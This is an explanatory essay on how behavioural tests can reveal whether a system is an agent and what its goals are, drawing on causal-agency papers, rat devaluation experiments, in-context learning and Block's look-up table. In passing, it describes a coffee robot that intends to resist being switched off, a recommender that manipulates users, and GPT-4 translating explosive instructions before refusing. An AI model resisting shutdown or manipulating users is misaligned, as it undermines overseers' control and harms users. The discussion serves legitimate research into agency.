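| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |

If only the ice changes, so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, the mouse should also switch. If the ice and the cheese both change, it should keep going the same way as before. A fall in $q$ from 0.9 to 0.6 makes going right less rewarding but still better than going left. Even an ideal agent would not respond to that change, so a failure to adapt is evidence against agency only if adapting would have increased the reward.

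### Separating ends from means

The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but presumably it wants only the cheese. To test this, the experimenter can break the link between position and cheese, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. No other variable in this small model depends on the cheese, so there is no later link to break, and the cheese counts as something the mouse values for its own sake.

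A second check is whether the mouse's choice depends on its effects. The experimenter makes the direction the mouse chooses irrelevant to where it lands. An agent should then stop responding to where the cheese usually is, because no choice will help it reach the cheese. A reflex that turned the mouse towards the smell of cheese would continue, so it would not count as a decision made to get the cheese.

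The same procedure could distinguish between two of the corridor agent's possible targets, the marked cell and the signal. Suppose a coin toss decides the signal on every try, wherever the agent goes. The agent that scores its routes uses only the signals, so with the same coin tosses it would choose the same sequence of routes whether or not the corridor was blocked. It would no longer adapt to walls, which would show that it had been reaching the marked cell as a means of getting the signal. A system that valued the cell itself would keep looking for a way there.

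Kenton and colleagues also use the procedure to question an earlier safety analysis of a content recommender. Everitt and others had proposed that the recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no reason to manipulate users' opinions. But if engineers fit that model to past users' behaviour, a change in how recommendations affect people will change the predicted clicks and therefore the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues treat the recommender's adaptation to its own influence on people as a sign that the influence is goal-directed.

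They prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must choose optimally after every change and break ties in a fixed way, so that they never switch without a reason. The experimenter must be able to make all the necessary changes, and the agents must be able to learn about them. In a later abstract, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, Kenton adds that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The result can depend on which variables the researcher includes.

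### Thermostats, trained policies and their makers

Suppose someone modifies a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But if its designers had known about the modified heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat and the process that created it do adapt when taken together, so together they count as an agent.

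Kenton and colleagues conclude that most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, are not agents on their own. After training, the policy is frozen and will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. They also conclude that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents often comes from the process that created them.

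This places the purpose of a thermostat partly outside the thermostat, which some readers found hard to accept. Commenting on a post that shares the paper's title, *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objects that most people think of agents as physical objects, and that a device combined with the history of its design is a strange sort of object. Ryan Carey asks how to decide what counts as a policy in a real system, and whether a spinal reflex would qualify. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replies that humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in another kind of world, so a reflex inherits its agency from evolution as the thermostat does from its designers. He contrasts such cases with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

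### A frozen network that learns within an episode

A network that learns in context has fixed weights, like the trained policies that Kenton and colleagues exclude, but it changes its behaviour when its actions stop working. Under a literal reading of their definition, it can qualify as an agent without its training process. This is an inference from the definition, and it depends on what counts as the policy.

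The mouse adapts only between placements. Kenton and colleagues call each placement an episode, but in the corridor it corresponds to a single try. If we treat each try as a separate run of the task, the agent's policy is the rule it follows on that try, given its current scores. The wall is then a lasting change to the environment, and the policy has changed in response by try seven. The unchanged weights don't matter here because the definition refers only to the policy.

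If we treat all ten tries as one run, the policy is the mapping from histories to actions, and the wall changes only the history. Only further training could change the mapping, so the frozen network is in the same position as the thermostat. The network behaves the same way under both descriptions.

An appendix to the paper gives some support for drawing the boundary around each try. In it, Kenton and colleagues analyse a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. They let its policy at the second step depend on what it chose and received at the first, and classify its choice as a decision aimed at the reward. The program can do this with a fixed update rule. In the comments, Everitt says they should have given this appendix more prominence, because repeated play is a natural way to separate mechanisms from events.

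Leventov objects that this separation assumes policies change slowly. People can abandon a policy after one surprising event, and so can any system that plans explicitly. The corridor planner could hit the new wall on try five, correct its map and set off north within the same try. If each try is the unit, the policy changes partway through a unit in which it is supposed to be fixed.

It also matters whether a system responds to a change by following the same policy or by adopting a new one. A mouse with a frozen policy of walking towards visible cheese will walk left when the cheese appears on the left instead of the right, but its policy hasn't changed. To test for adaptation, an experimenter could make the ice send the mouse the wrong way most of the time. A mouse with the frozen policy would keep aiming at the cheese and usually miss, while one that learned from its failures would start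 aiming away from it. A network that learns in context observes the record of its past tries, so whether its response counts as adaptation depends again on where one draws the boundary.

Even with the boundary around each try, a system can adapt only to changes that it can detect. Suppose the mouse learns only whether it got the cheese, and begins with a 1 per cent suspicion that $q$ has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1. While it keeps going to the right, each failure multiplies the odds of a change by $0.7/0.3$, and each success divides them by the same amount. The starting odds are 99 to 1 against a change, so the mouse needs six more failures than successes before a change is more likely than not, since $(7/3)^5 \approx 69$ and $(7/3)^6 \approx 161$. If the change has happened, this takes 15 placements on average. An experimenter who stopped after five would see no adaptation, even from a mouse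 that reasoned perfectly.

Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the policy only after learning has settled, which strictly requires infinitely many runs. But the corridor agent has only ten tries before the experimenter clears its memory. A slower rule, such as the one that averages all its signals, would not appear to adapt in a ten-try episode but would appear to adapt in a longer one.

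The definition is also easy to meet. The paper's procedure draws a causal link between the environment and a system's policy if any change in the environment changes the policy. If the boundary is drawn around each try, the system with a stored list of routes therefore also counts as adapting to the wall, although it can handle fewer changes than the scoring agent. A yes-or-no definition doesn't capture that difference.

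### Securing the outcome in advance

Another way to find out why a system acts is to guarantee a particular outcome whatever the system does, and see whether it still acts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of intention on this test. Alice waters her plants, but would stop if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

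Intended outcomes include means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it would skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed without its effort. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would also distinguish the coffee from the steps towards it. An agent can also have several reasons for an action. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax, and she might stop only if all three were guaranteed anyway. The definition therefore allows the experimenter to guarantee a set of outcomes, as long as no smaller set would have the same effect.

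For use on real systems, Ward and colleagues give a version that needs only behaviour. Let $\Gamma$ be the function that gives the system's policy in each environment, $M$ the original environment and $M_Y$ the same environment with the outcomes $Y$ secured at the values they had under the original policy. Leaving aside some details about chance, the system intended $Y$ if

$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma(M_Y)$$

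and $Y$ contains nothing unnecessary. They prove that this agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and desires if the system always chooses the best policy and changes policy only when it gains by doing so. Without those conditions, the behavioural version could attribute intentions to almost anything that responds to a change.

Suppose that in the corridor the signal is 1 from try five onward, whatever the agent does. The scoring agent never registers a failure, so it walks into the wall for the rest of the episode, whereas in the original record it went north on try seven. So it had gone north for the sake of the signal. It also never reaches the marked cell again, which suggests that the cell had no value for it apart from the signal. But if the experimenter fixes the signal at 1 only from try eight, the agent continues north as before, because the northern route was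 already producing a 1 and the agent can't discover that the corridor would now produce a 1 too without trying it. The test would then wrongly indicate that the signal wasn't the reason for its choice.

Ward and colleagues apply their definition to trained systems. In the video game CoinRun, the player should collect a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end of each level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, the agent carried on to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it met their criterion for intending to get the coin.

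Ward and colleagues also test GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and cite in-context learning as a reason to treat it as a system that adapts. Everitt and Matt MacDermott worked on both papers, so this is some evidence that the research group is willing to count adaptation with fixed weights. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues infer that it intended the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

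One result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted the model to the purpose of the instructions, or changed how it balanced helpfulness against harmlessness. In either case, the sentence changed more than whether the user already knew how to make C-4. This is a general difficulty in testing systems that are told of a change through their input, because the words that describe the change can also affect their behaviour in other ways.

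### Functional agency and degrees of adaptation

More recent work still requires adaptation but adds other conditions and treats agency as a matter of degree. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adopt Kenton and colleagues' idea and call their version functional agency. A system has it if it can choose actions that serve some objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt to maintain or improve its performance when that relation changes. They exclude the thermostat, which has no such representation and never adapts. They say language models qualify to some degree, because they use the conversation so far to adjust their responses "without changing internal parameters".

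Miehling and colleagues therefore say explicitly that adaptation with fixed weights can count, which can only be inferred from Kenton and colleagues' definition. They rank it below the adaptation of a robotic gripper that updates its own policy's parameters, and below that of people, who can recognise that their whole approach is wrong and replace it. They also rank language models low on representing outcomes, crediting them only with correlations between prompts and responses. By that standard, the corridor agent's three scores might be enough, since they record how well each route has worked. The stored list of routes would probably fail because it contains no information about outcomes, even though it responds to the wall.

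Functional agency is the ability to choose means to an objective that someone has already specified. Miehling and colleagues distinguish this from setting one's own ends, which they regard as a stronger form of autonomy. Their definition can therefore help determine whether the corridor agent is pursuing a given target competently, but not whether the target is the marked cell or the signal.

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat speed of adaptation as one of several dimensions of agency. They propose measuring separately how fast a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, which changes in the environment it can handle and how readily it can take on a new goal. A person can adapt to cold quickly by putting on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. A fast switch in the corridor would count as evidence of speed but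 would not settle the other three.

An observer may know that a system adapts without being able to predict how. In 2025, Bellot, Richens and Everitt, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, modelled an agent as using its own causal model of the world to choose a policy in changed environments. They call an AI system weakly predictable under a given change if at least one of its actions is provably worse than another. If the mouse avoids inferior actions, ruling out one action is enough to predict what it will do, because it has only two choices. In the corridor, ruling out one route would still leave two.

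## The view that learning during the test is a confound

Kenton and colleagues count adaptation as a sign of agency. According to the confound argument, adaptation that depends on feedback during the test makes the test harder to interpret. Animal-learning researchers faced a similar problem when they asked whether a rat presses a lever to get food or only because food followed pressing in the past. They changed how much the rat wanted the food, then let it press the lever without giving it food.

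### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. To do this, they let the rats eat the relevant food and made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. Finally, they gave both groups an extinction test, in which the lever was available but pressing it no longer produced food.

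The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls, whether the two foods had come on separate days or alternated within each session. Both groups had learned to avoid a food, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed only in whether pressing had produced the food they now avoided.

This result is hard to explain if rewards only strengthen a link between a situation and a response. A rat with such a link would press because it was in the box with the lever, and the link would contain no information about the food. Making the rat ill after it ate the food would not change the link, because the illness would not follow pressing. The rats must therefore have learned which food pressing produced, and combined that knowledge with their new dislike of the food. This procedure, called outcome devaluation, became a standard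 test of whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome.

### Why the test withholds the reward

If the rats received the spoiled food during the test, they could learn at the lever that pressing now had a bad result. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes the experiment in numbers. During training, pressing the lever and then entering the food tray brings a reward of 1, but after the food has been paired with poison, its value is −1.

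Suppose a simple agent stores a single value for pressing, which training has raised to 1. It presses as long as this value is above zero, and after each press it moves the value halfway towards the value of the result. Spoiling the food does not change the stored value, because the agent has not pressed since. A planner would work out that pressing leads to food now worth −1, and would not press at all.

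If the experimenter delivers the food during the test, the simple agent's first press lowers its stored value from 1 to 0, and the agent stops. Over a half-hour session, it would look almost the same as the planner. If no food arrives, the value falls to 0.5, then 0.25, and stays above zero, so the agent keeps pressing, just as it would if the food were still good, and is easy to tell apart from the planner.

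Rats can show the same difference between tests. In *Stimulus control of habits*, a 2023 experiment, rats learned which of two levers to press in response to each of two stimuli. Some then acquired an aversion to the sucrose pellets they had been earning. In a test without pellets, these rats pressed the correct lever about as often as rats with no aversion. When the experimenters brought the pellets back, the rats with the aversion pressed much less. If the experimenters had run only the test with pellets, the result would have suggested that the rats had been pressing for the pellets all along.

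Feedback can also hide differences between two actions of the same animal. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for sucrose, or to do the reverse. Half received lithium chloride immediately after a session with sucrose. The others received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. In a test without sucrose, the first group performed the second action less often than the other rats, but the first action just as often. When sucrose was available again, the first group soon reduced both actions.

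Another experiment in the same paper complicates the idea of testing what an animal already wants. Rats that tasted the sucrose again after the illness, but before the test, performed the first action less often than rats that tasted only water. Balleine and Dickinson had argued that a rat must taste the food again and discover that it now dislikes it before the dislike can affect how it acts, although they note that Robert Rescorla found effects without a second taste. If Balleine and Dickinson are right, changing the goal itself takes some learning. The experimenter ensures that this learning happens before the test so that it cannot be confused with learning about the lever.

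### The corridor agent without a signal

Withholding a reward can still give an agent feedback, because the absence of a reward can be informative. Suppose the corridor agent has succeeded on its first four tries, and the experimenter then fixes the signal at 0. The agent takes the corridor twice, then the northern route, the southern route, the corridor and the northern route again. It would take the same routes in the same order whether the corridor was open or blocked. If the corridor is blocked, however, the agent reaches the marked cell on tries seven, eight and ten, and so appears to have found ways round the wall.

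The control group deals with this problem in the devaluation experiment, because both groups stop receiving food and a decline they share cannot explain the difference between them. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, warn that test length still matters. The difference between groups is often largest at the beginning and shrinks as all the animals stop pressing, so counting presses over a long period may hide it.

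If the experimenter instead switches off the signal entirely, the scores stay as they are, and the agent keeps taking the corridor and walking into the wall. A planner that can see the wall would correct its map and go around. The planner is also learning during the test, but only about the layout, since no signal teaches it which route is rewarded. The remedy from animal research therefore allows a system to keep learning in some ways, and only prevents it from learning by reward which action to take, which is how the confound argument explains the corridor record.

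### Long training and habits

Christopher Adams's 1982 paper, *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, suggested that the way an animal controls an action can change with practice. Rats trained with 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after he made the food unappealing to them, but rats trained with 500 did not. The usual interpretation is that the rats at first pressed to get the food and later pressed out of habit, in response to the lever and its surroundings.

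If this is right, training can remove an action's dependence on its outcome without changing how the action looks. But Watson and colleagues report that other researchers have found the effect of extra training hard to replicate when reward depends on the number of presses. The amount of practice also matters less than the contrast between 100 and 500 presses suggests. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) reports that about 360 rewards can produce a habit when rats are free to press throughout a session. When pressing earned rewards only during a 30-second tone, rats in his laboratory were still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards.

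One difference was that only about half of the tones had brought a reward. When the experimenters made sure that every tone brought at least one, the rats formed a habit. Rats that earned rewards in only half of the tones did not, although both groups earned the same number overall. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to an action when its reward is predictable, which allows the action to become automatic.

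Studies of people also make it hard to treat insensitivity to devaluation as proof of a habit. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports that extensive training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students for either one day or three, then made one outcome cost them money. The extra training had no effect. The devaluation had tended to work less well on the students who kept responding for the devalued outcome, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. At least some of them were probably still pursuing an outcome they thought was worth having.

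Watson and colleagues list other reasons why responding might not fall, such as confusion or a decision to explore once the rewards stop. If responding does not fall in a devaluation test, the cause may therefore be a habit, a weak devaluation or a poor test. The test is more informative when responding falls without feedback and falls further than in a control group, which is good evidence that the outcome's value was guiding the action.

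### How a habit can imitate planning

The two-step task is another attempt to tell planning from habit, and it relies on feedback throughout. Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced it in *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011). A person chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to place X with probability 0.7 and to place Y with probability 0.3, and option B reverses these probabilities. Each place gives a reward with a probability that changes slowly. The original task also includes a choice within each place, but this doesn't change the logic.

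A planner values the first choice by combining these probabilities with its current estimates of what the places are worth, $V_X$ and $V_Y$:

$$Q(A) = 0.7V_X + 0.3V_Y, \qquad Q(B) = 0.3V_X + 0.7V_Y.$$

Suppose the planner chooses A, lands in Y by an unlikely route and receives a reward. It raises its estimate of $V_Y$, which increases the value of B by more than twice as much as the value of A. The planner is then more likely to switch to B, whereas a simple learner that only strengthens whichever choice came before a reward is more likely to repeat A.

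*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) used simulations to show that a system can produce the planner's pattern without planning. Its habit-like learner treats the previous result as a cue for the next choice. Because a place that just gave a reward will probably give another, ordinary reward learning can teach the learner four fixed responses. The table shows which choice each strategy favours after the person chooses A.

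| Place reached | Reward | Simple learner | Planner | Habit cued by the last result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (likely) | yes | A | A | A |
| X (likely) | no | B | B | B |
| Y (unlikely) | yes | A | B | B |
| Y (unlikely) | no | B | A | A |

The last two columns are identical, although the cued habit never uses the probabilities that link options to places. It only requires having learned, for example, that B tends to be rewarded after a reward in Y. Akam and colleagues also found that apparently harmless changes to the task can make even a simple learner look like a planner in the standard analysis, which compares each choice with the events of the previous trial.

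Changing which option leads to which place would distinguish the planner from the habit. The experimenter could make A lead mostly to Y and let the person observe this several times without rewards. Once rewards resume, a planner should choose A after a reward in Y, while the cued habit would still choose B until new rewards had retrained it. As in the devaluation experiment, the system has to use new information before rewards can teach it how.

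### Networks that learn from reward

In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained one of their recurrent networks on the two-step task with a method that makes rewarded actions more likely and does not plan. They then froze its weights and found that its choices followed the planner's pattern, including the tendency to switch after an unlikely route had led to a reward. They proposed that dopamine might train the brain's prefrontal cortex in a similar way, so that the cortex becomes able to run its own learning procedure.

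A training method without planning can therefore produce a system that behaves like a planner. The network might have learned to combine the probabilities, or it might have learned something closer to the cued habit. Its choices fit both explanations, and looking for a search procedure inside the network would be a different kind of test. Either way, the network must use the last result to choose well, so learning during the test is part of the behaviour that makes it look like a planner.

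This line of work soon moved beyond small choice tasks. The agents in RL² (2016) used one run through a maze to shorten the next. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team (2023) trained an agent called AdA on a vast range of tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds. AdA received a description of its goal but often had to experiment to learn how objects combined to make other objects. With its weights fixed, it learned to solve unfamiliar problems within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did.

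Researchers have since found similar learning in language models. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, repeatedly gave a model the same task, along with all its earlier answers and a numerical reward for each. The answers improved as this record grew. The tasks included creative writing, simulated science experiments, and using arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains language models to get better at learning across attempts.

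Several things could determine where the behaviour of these systems ends up. AdA has a description of its goal, Song and colleagues' model has the task and the rewards in its context, and the agent in the corridor has a visible mark and a signal. Critics who call learning a confound sometimes make different claims about these cases, and each claim needs a separate answer.

### The behaviour may be new

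One claim is that the system acquired the behaviour only during the test. The corridor agent had no preference for the northern route on its first try, and acquired one from two failures and the successes that followed. Those later successes therefore cannot show that the agent was already disposed to go north. On this view, the experimenter taught the agent a preference and then mistook it for one the agent had at the start.

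Learning during the test is a confound for claims that the agent already knew the route. But attributing a goal to the agent is a claim about the outcome it pursues, and that claim is compatible with the agent learning the means during the test. A person heading home may discover a second road there only because the usual one is closed, but they already wanted to get home before they found it.

Something the agent brought to the test must still explain why it ended up at the marked cell. The experimenter can check this by clearing the agent's memory and repeating the episode with different walls. If the agent finds an open route to the marked cell each time, its disposition to get there must come from something that wasn't erased, such as the update rule in its weights. If it reaches the cell only after certain experiences within an episode, those experiences may have given it the target.

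Repeated episodes don't show what the agent knew or wanted before its first feedback. The rats in the devaluation experiment knew which food pressing produced, and they used that knowledge before they had any chance to learn that pressing was now a bad idea. The scoring agent has no comparable knowledge. Its score of 0.50 for the corridor represents how rewarding the route is likely to be, but contains no information about where the route leads. If the experimenter made the marked cell undesirable between tries, the agent could not use that fact until a signal changed its scores.

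The confound claim is therefore a strong objection to the view that the agent began the test with a representation of the marked cell as something it wanted, but a much weaker objection to the view that it began with a disposition to reach that cell by whatever route worked.

### Skill at learning without a standing goal

A system could also adapt because it is good at learning, without having any goal that lasts from one task to the next. AdA, the clearest example, can pursue a different goal in each task with the same weights. Its fast adaptation shows that it can work out how to achieve many goals, but gives little reason to think it favours any of them when it has no task.

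Defenders of the behavioural view can agree that skill and goals differ, but skill alone does not explain where a system ends up. A good learner could use its skill to reach the marked cell or to avoid it. If it reaches the same cell across many changes in layout, something must be directing its skill there. That direction might come from its weights, an instruction or the signal, and only some of these would give it a standing goal.

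Two update rules illustrate the difference. The signal-scoring agent in the corridor moves a route's score halfway towards the signal. Suppose an arrival-scoring agent has the same starting scores but ignores the signal. It moves a route's score halfway towards 1 if it ends the try on the marked cell, and halfway towards 0 otherwise. Both agents learn equally fast, and neither changes its weights.

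In the original experiment, the signal is 1 exactly when the agent reaches the marked cell, so the two agents produce identical records. But if the signal changed, the arrival-scoring agent would keep looking for a way to the marked cell. Its learned update rule always favours the same outcome, so it meets the behavioural criterion for having that outcome as a goal. Learning during the test doesn't count against this, because the agent reaches the marked cell by learning.

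The critic is right that the experimenter cannot tell from the original record whether the agent is of this kind. To find out, the experimenter needs a case in which reaching the marked cell no longer produces the signal.

### Feedback as the source of the target

The most serious claim is that the feedback supplies the target. An experimenter who gives a signal of 1 at the marked cell is telling a good learner where to go. When the agent goes there, the experimenter may be observing the effect of the signal she chose. If she had chosen a different signal, the same agent might have appeared to have a different goal.

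Reversing the feedback tests this. Suppose the episode continues past try ten with the corridor still blocked, but from try eleven the signal is 0 if the agent reaches the marked cell and 1 if it does not. The signal-scoring agent begins with scores of 0.24 for the corridor, 0.96 for the northern route and 0.30 for the southern route.

| Try | Signal-scoring agent takes | Reaches the mark | Signal | New score for that route | Arrival-scoring agent takes |
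|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | northern | yes | 0 | 0.48 | northern |
| 12 | northern | yes | 0 | 0.24 | northern |
| 13 | southern | yes | 0 | 0.15 | northern |
| 14 | corridor | no | 1 | 0.62 | northern |
| 15 | corridor | no | 1 | 0.81 | northern |

After three tries with a signal of 0, the signal-scoring agent returns to the corridor and runs into the wall. This now gives a signal of 1, so the agent keeps doing it for the rest of the episode. The arrival-scoring agent, whose record matched the other's for ten tries, keeps going north and receives 0 every time.

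On the behavioural view, the signal-scoring agent has a fixed target, which is the signal. It goes round the wall or walks into it depending on which brings a 1. Learning during the test therefore did not prevent the experimenter from finding the target.

A critic could reply that calling the signal a target makes the claim trivial, because any system that learns from reward would then have reward as its goal. This has some force, since a signal that only adjusts the agent's scores may cause the behaviour without the agent representing it. Behavioural accounts do not require such a representation, and their defenders can point out that the target still supports a prediction. An observer who thought the agent wanted the marked cell would mispredict its behaviour from try thirteen onward, while one who thought it followed the signal would expect it to leave routes that bring 0.

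The test should reverse the effect of an animal's movements without changing the value of the outcome, as Hershberger (1986) did in *An approach through the looking-glass*. He put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so they could reach it only by walking away from it. For the others, it moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it for longer than usual.

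Across 100 trials each, the chicks that had to walk away from the cup to reach it mostly chased it and drove it further off. They reached it on 22 per cent of trials when all their visible surroundings moved with the cup, and on 35 per cent when only the cup moved. The other chicks reached it on 94 and 99 per cent of trials in the same two conditions. When the cup stayed still in the final trials, every group reached it at least 96 per cent of the time.

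The chicks failed to find another way to reach the food, but few people would conclude that they did not want it. Their mistakes help to identify the target, because they kept running towards the cup. Hershberger took the result as evidence that approach is an automatic process that corrects what the animal sees, and that it works only while moving forward brings the food closer. The occasional successes might also have encouraged the chicks to keep running. A reversal of this kind tests whether a system can learn new ways to reach its target. To find out whether that target is the outcome or the feedback, the experimenter has to change which outcome brings the reward.

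With a language model, the experimenter could keep the written instruction the same but reverse the reward scores given after each attempt. For example, the instruction might be to make 24, while correct answers score 0 and incorrect ones score 1. A model that starts giving incorrect answers either is following the scores or has inferred from them that the experimenter wants something else. Telling the model that the scores are faulty might separate these explanations, but it would also be a new instruction.

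If the model continues to make 24, it might be following the instruction, or it might be bad at learning from the reward numbers. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, found that the simplest way of putting past answers and rewards into the context failed badly because the models did not explore enough. A model that never tries an incorrect answer can't discover that incorrect answers are rewarded. The experimenter would therefore need to put some incorrect answers and their rewards into the context, and to check on a neutral task that the model can use such a record to change its answers.

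## The view that a goal must be found inside the system

Moving the mark or reversing the feedback can narrow down what an agent is pursuing, but both are tests of behaviour. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that no record of behaviour is enough to show that a system has a goal. On their view, a system has a goal only if it contains a representation of an outcome and that representation guides its actions. Two systems could then behave identically in every possible test even though only one of them had a goal.

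### A table with a detour for every obstacle

The classic argument of this kind is about intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block attacks the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything a person might type. He imagines programmers who write an enormous but finite list of every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party's remarks are all sensible. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Its replies would always be sensible, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

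He thinks a system can be intelligent without working the way people do, so Martians with very different mental processes could be intelligent. He claims only that some internal processes rule out intelligence, even when the behaviour is perfect. He compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence of his own intelligence.

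In a similar version of the corridor case, the agent can see the whole grid at the start of each try. Its programmers have stored a shortest path to the marked cell for every arrangement of walls that leaves a way through. The agent looks up the current arrangement and replays the stored moves. It passes every test that consists of moving walls, and it scores the same on Braithwaite's measure of plasticity as a planner with a perfect map. But it never compares a path with the marked cell. By Block's reasoning, the purpose behind the detours belongs to the programmers.

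The step from intelligence to goals is open to challenge. Someone who thinks a thermostat has a simple goal can accept that the table is as unintelligent as a toaster and still say that the table has a goal. But Block thinks an older argument already defeats behaviourism about desires. A person who wants an ice cream will take one only if he knows what it is, and not if he thinks it is axle grease offered as a joke. His dispositions therefore depend on his beliefs as well as his desire, so no list of dispositions defines the desire by itself. Dennett avoids part of this difficulty in his intentional stance by attributing beliefs and desires together, but he still judges the attributions by how well they predict behaviour.

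### The reply that nobody could build the table

A behaviourist may answer that such tables are physically impossible. Block considers this objection and supplies rough numbers for it. If $10^{15}$ sentences of twenty words make sense, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the number of possible strings is

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500},$$

which exceeds the number of particles in the universe. The grid needs a smaller table, but its $2^{100}$ arrangements still come to about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A computer that wrote a billion entries a second would take roughly 40 trillion years to fill it. Any real system that copes with so many layouts must work out at least some of its detours.

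Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only needs to be logically possible. He also considers an amended definition, on which a system must respond sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This amendment puts a condition on the system's internal processing, so anyone who adopts it concedes his main point.

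A behaviourist about goals makes the same concession if she says that the table doesn't count because nobody could build it. She is then using the many successful detours as evidence that the system computes them. That inference is reasonable, but it makes having a goal depend on the computation. To avoid the concession, she would have to say that the table would have a goal if it existed.

The inference also depends on how varied the test is, since a short table could cover the corridor's eight layouts. Ruling out a table doesn't establish much about what the system uses instead. Block describes a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the motion of every particle in that person's body. This computer might avoid the exponential growth of a table, but he still doubts that it would be intelligent.

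### Searching for an outcome and behaving as if

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer by an internal process that a researcher could look for. A system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective that it explicitly represents. Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the search was done by the person who designed it.

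"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that is itself an optimizer, and mesa-objective for the objective that guides its search. The paper distinguishes this from the behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Everything, even a bottle cap, has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense, since an observer can always assign a score of 1 to whatever it does and 0 to anything else.

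The look-up table fails their test because it stores a separate output for each input and performs no search. The corridor planner passes because it does search. The agent that scores routes by their signals is a borderline case, since it picks the highest of three scores but contains no representation of the marked cell. The agent that scores routes by arrival does contain a reference to that cell, but uses it only after a try, to judge where the route led. It therefore represents an outcome and uses it to guide later actions, but never searches for a way to reach it. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

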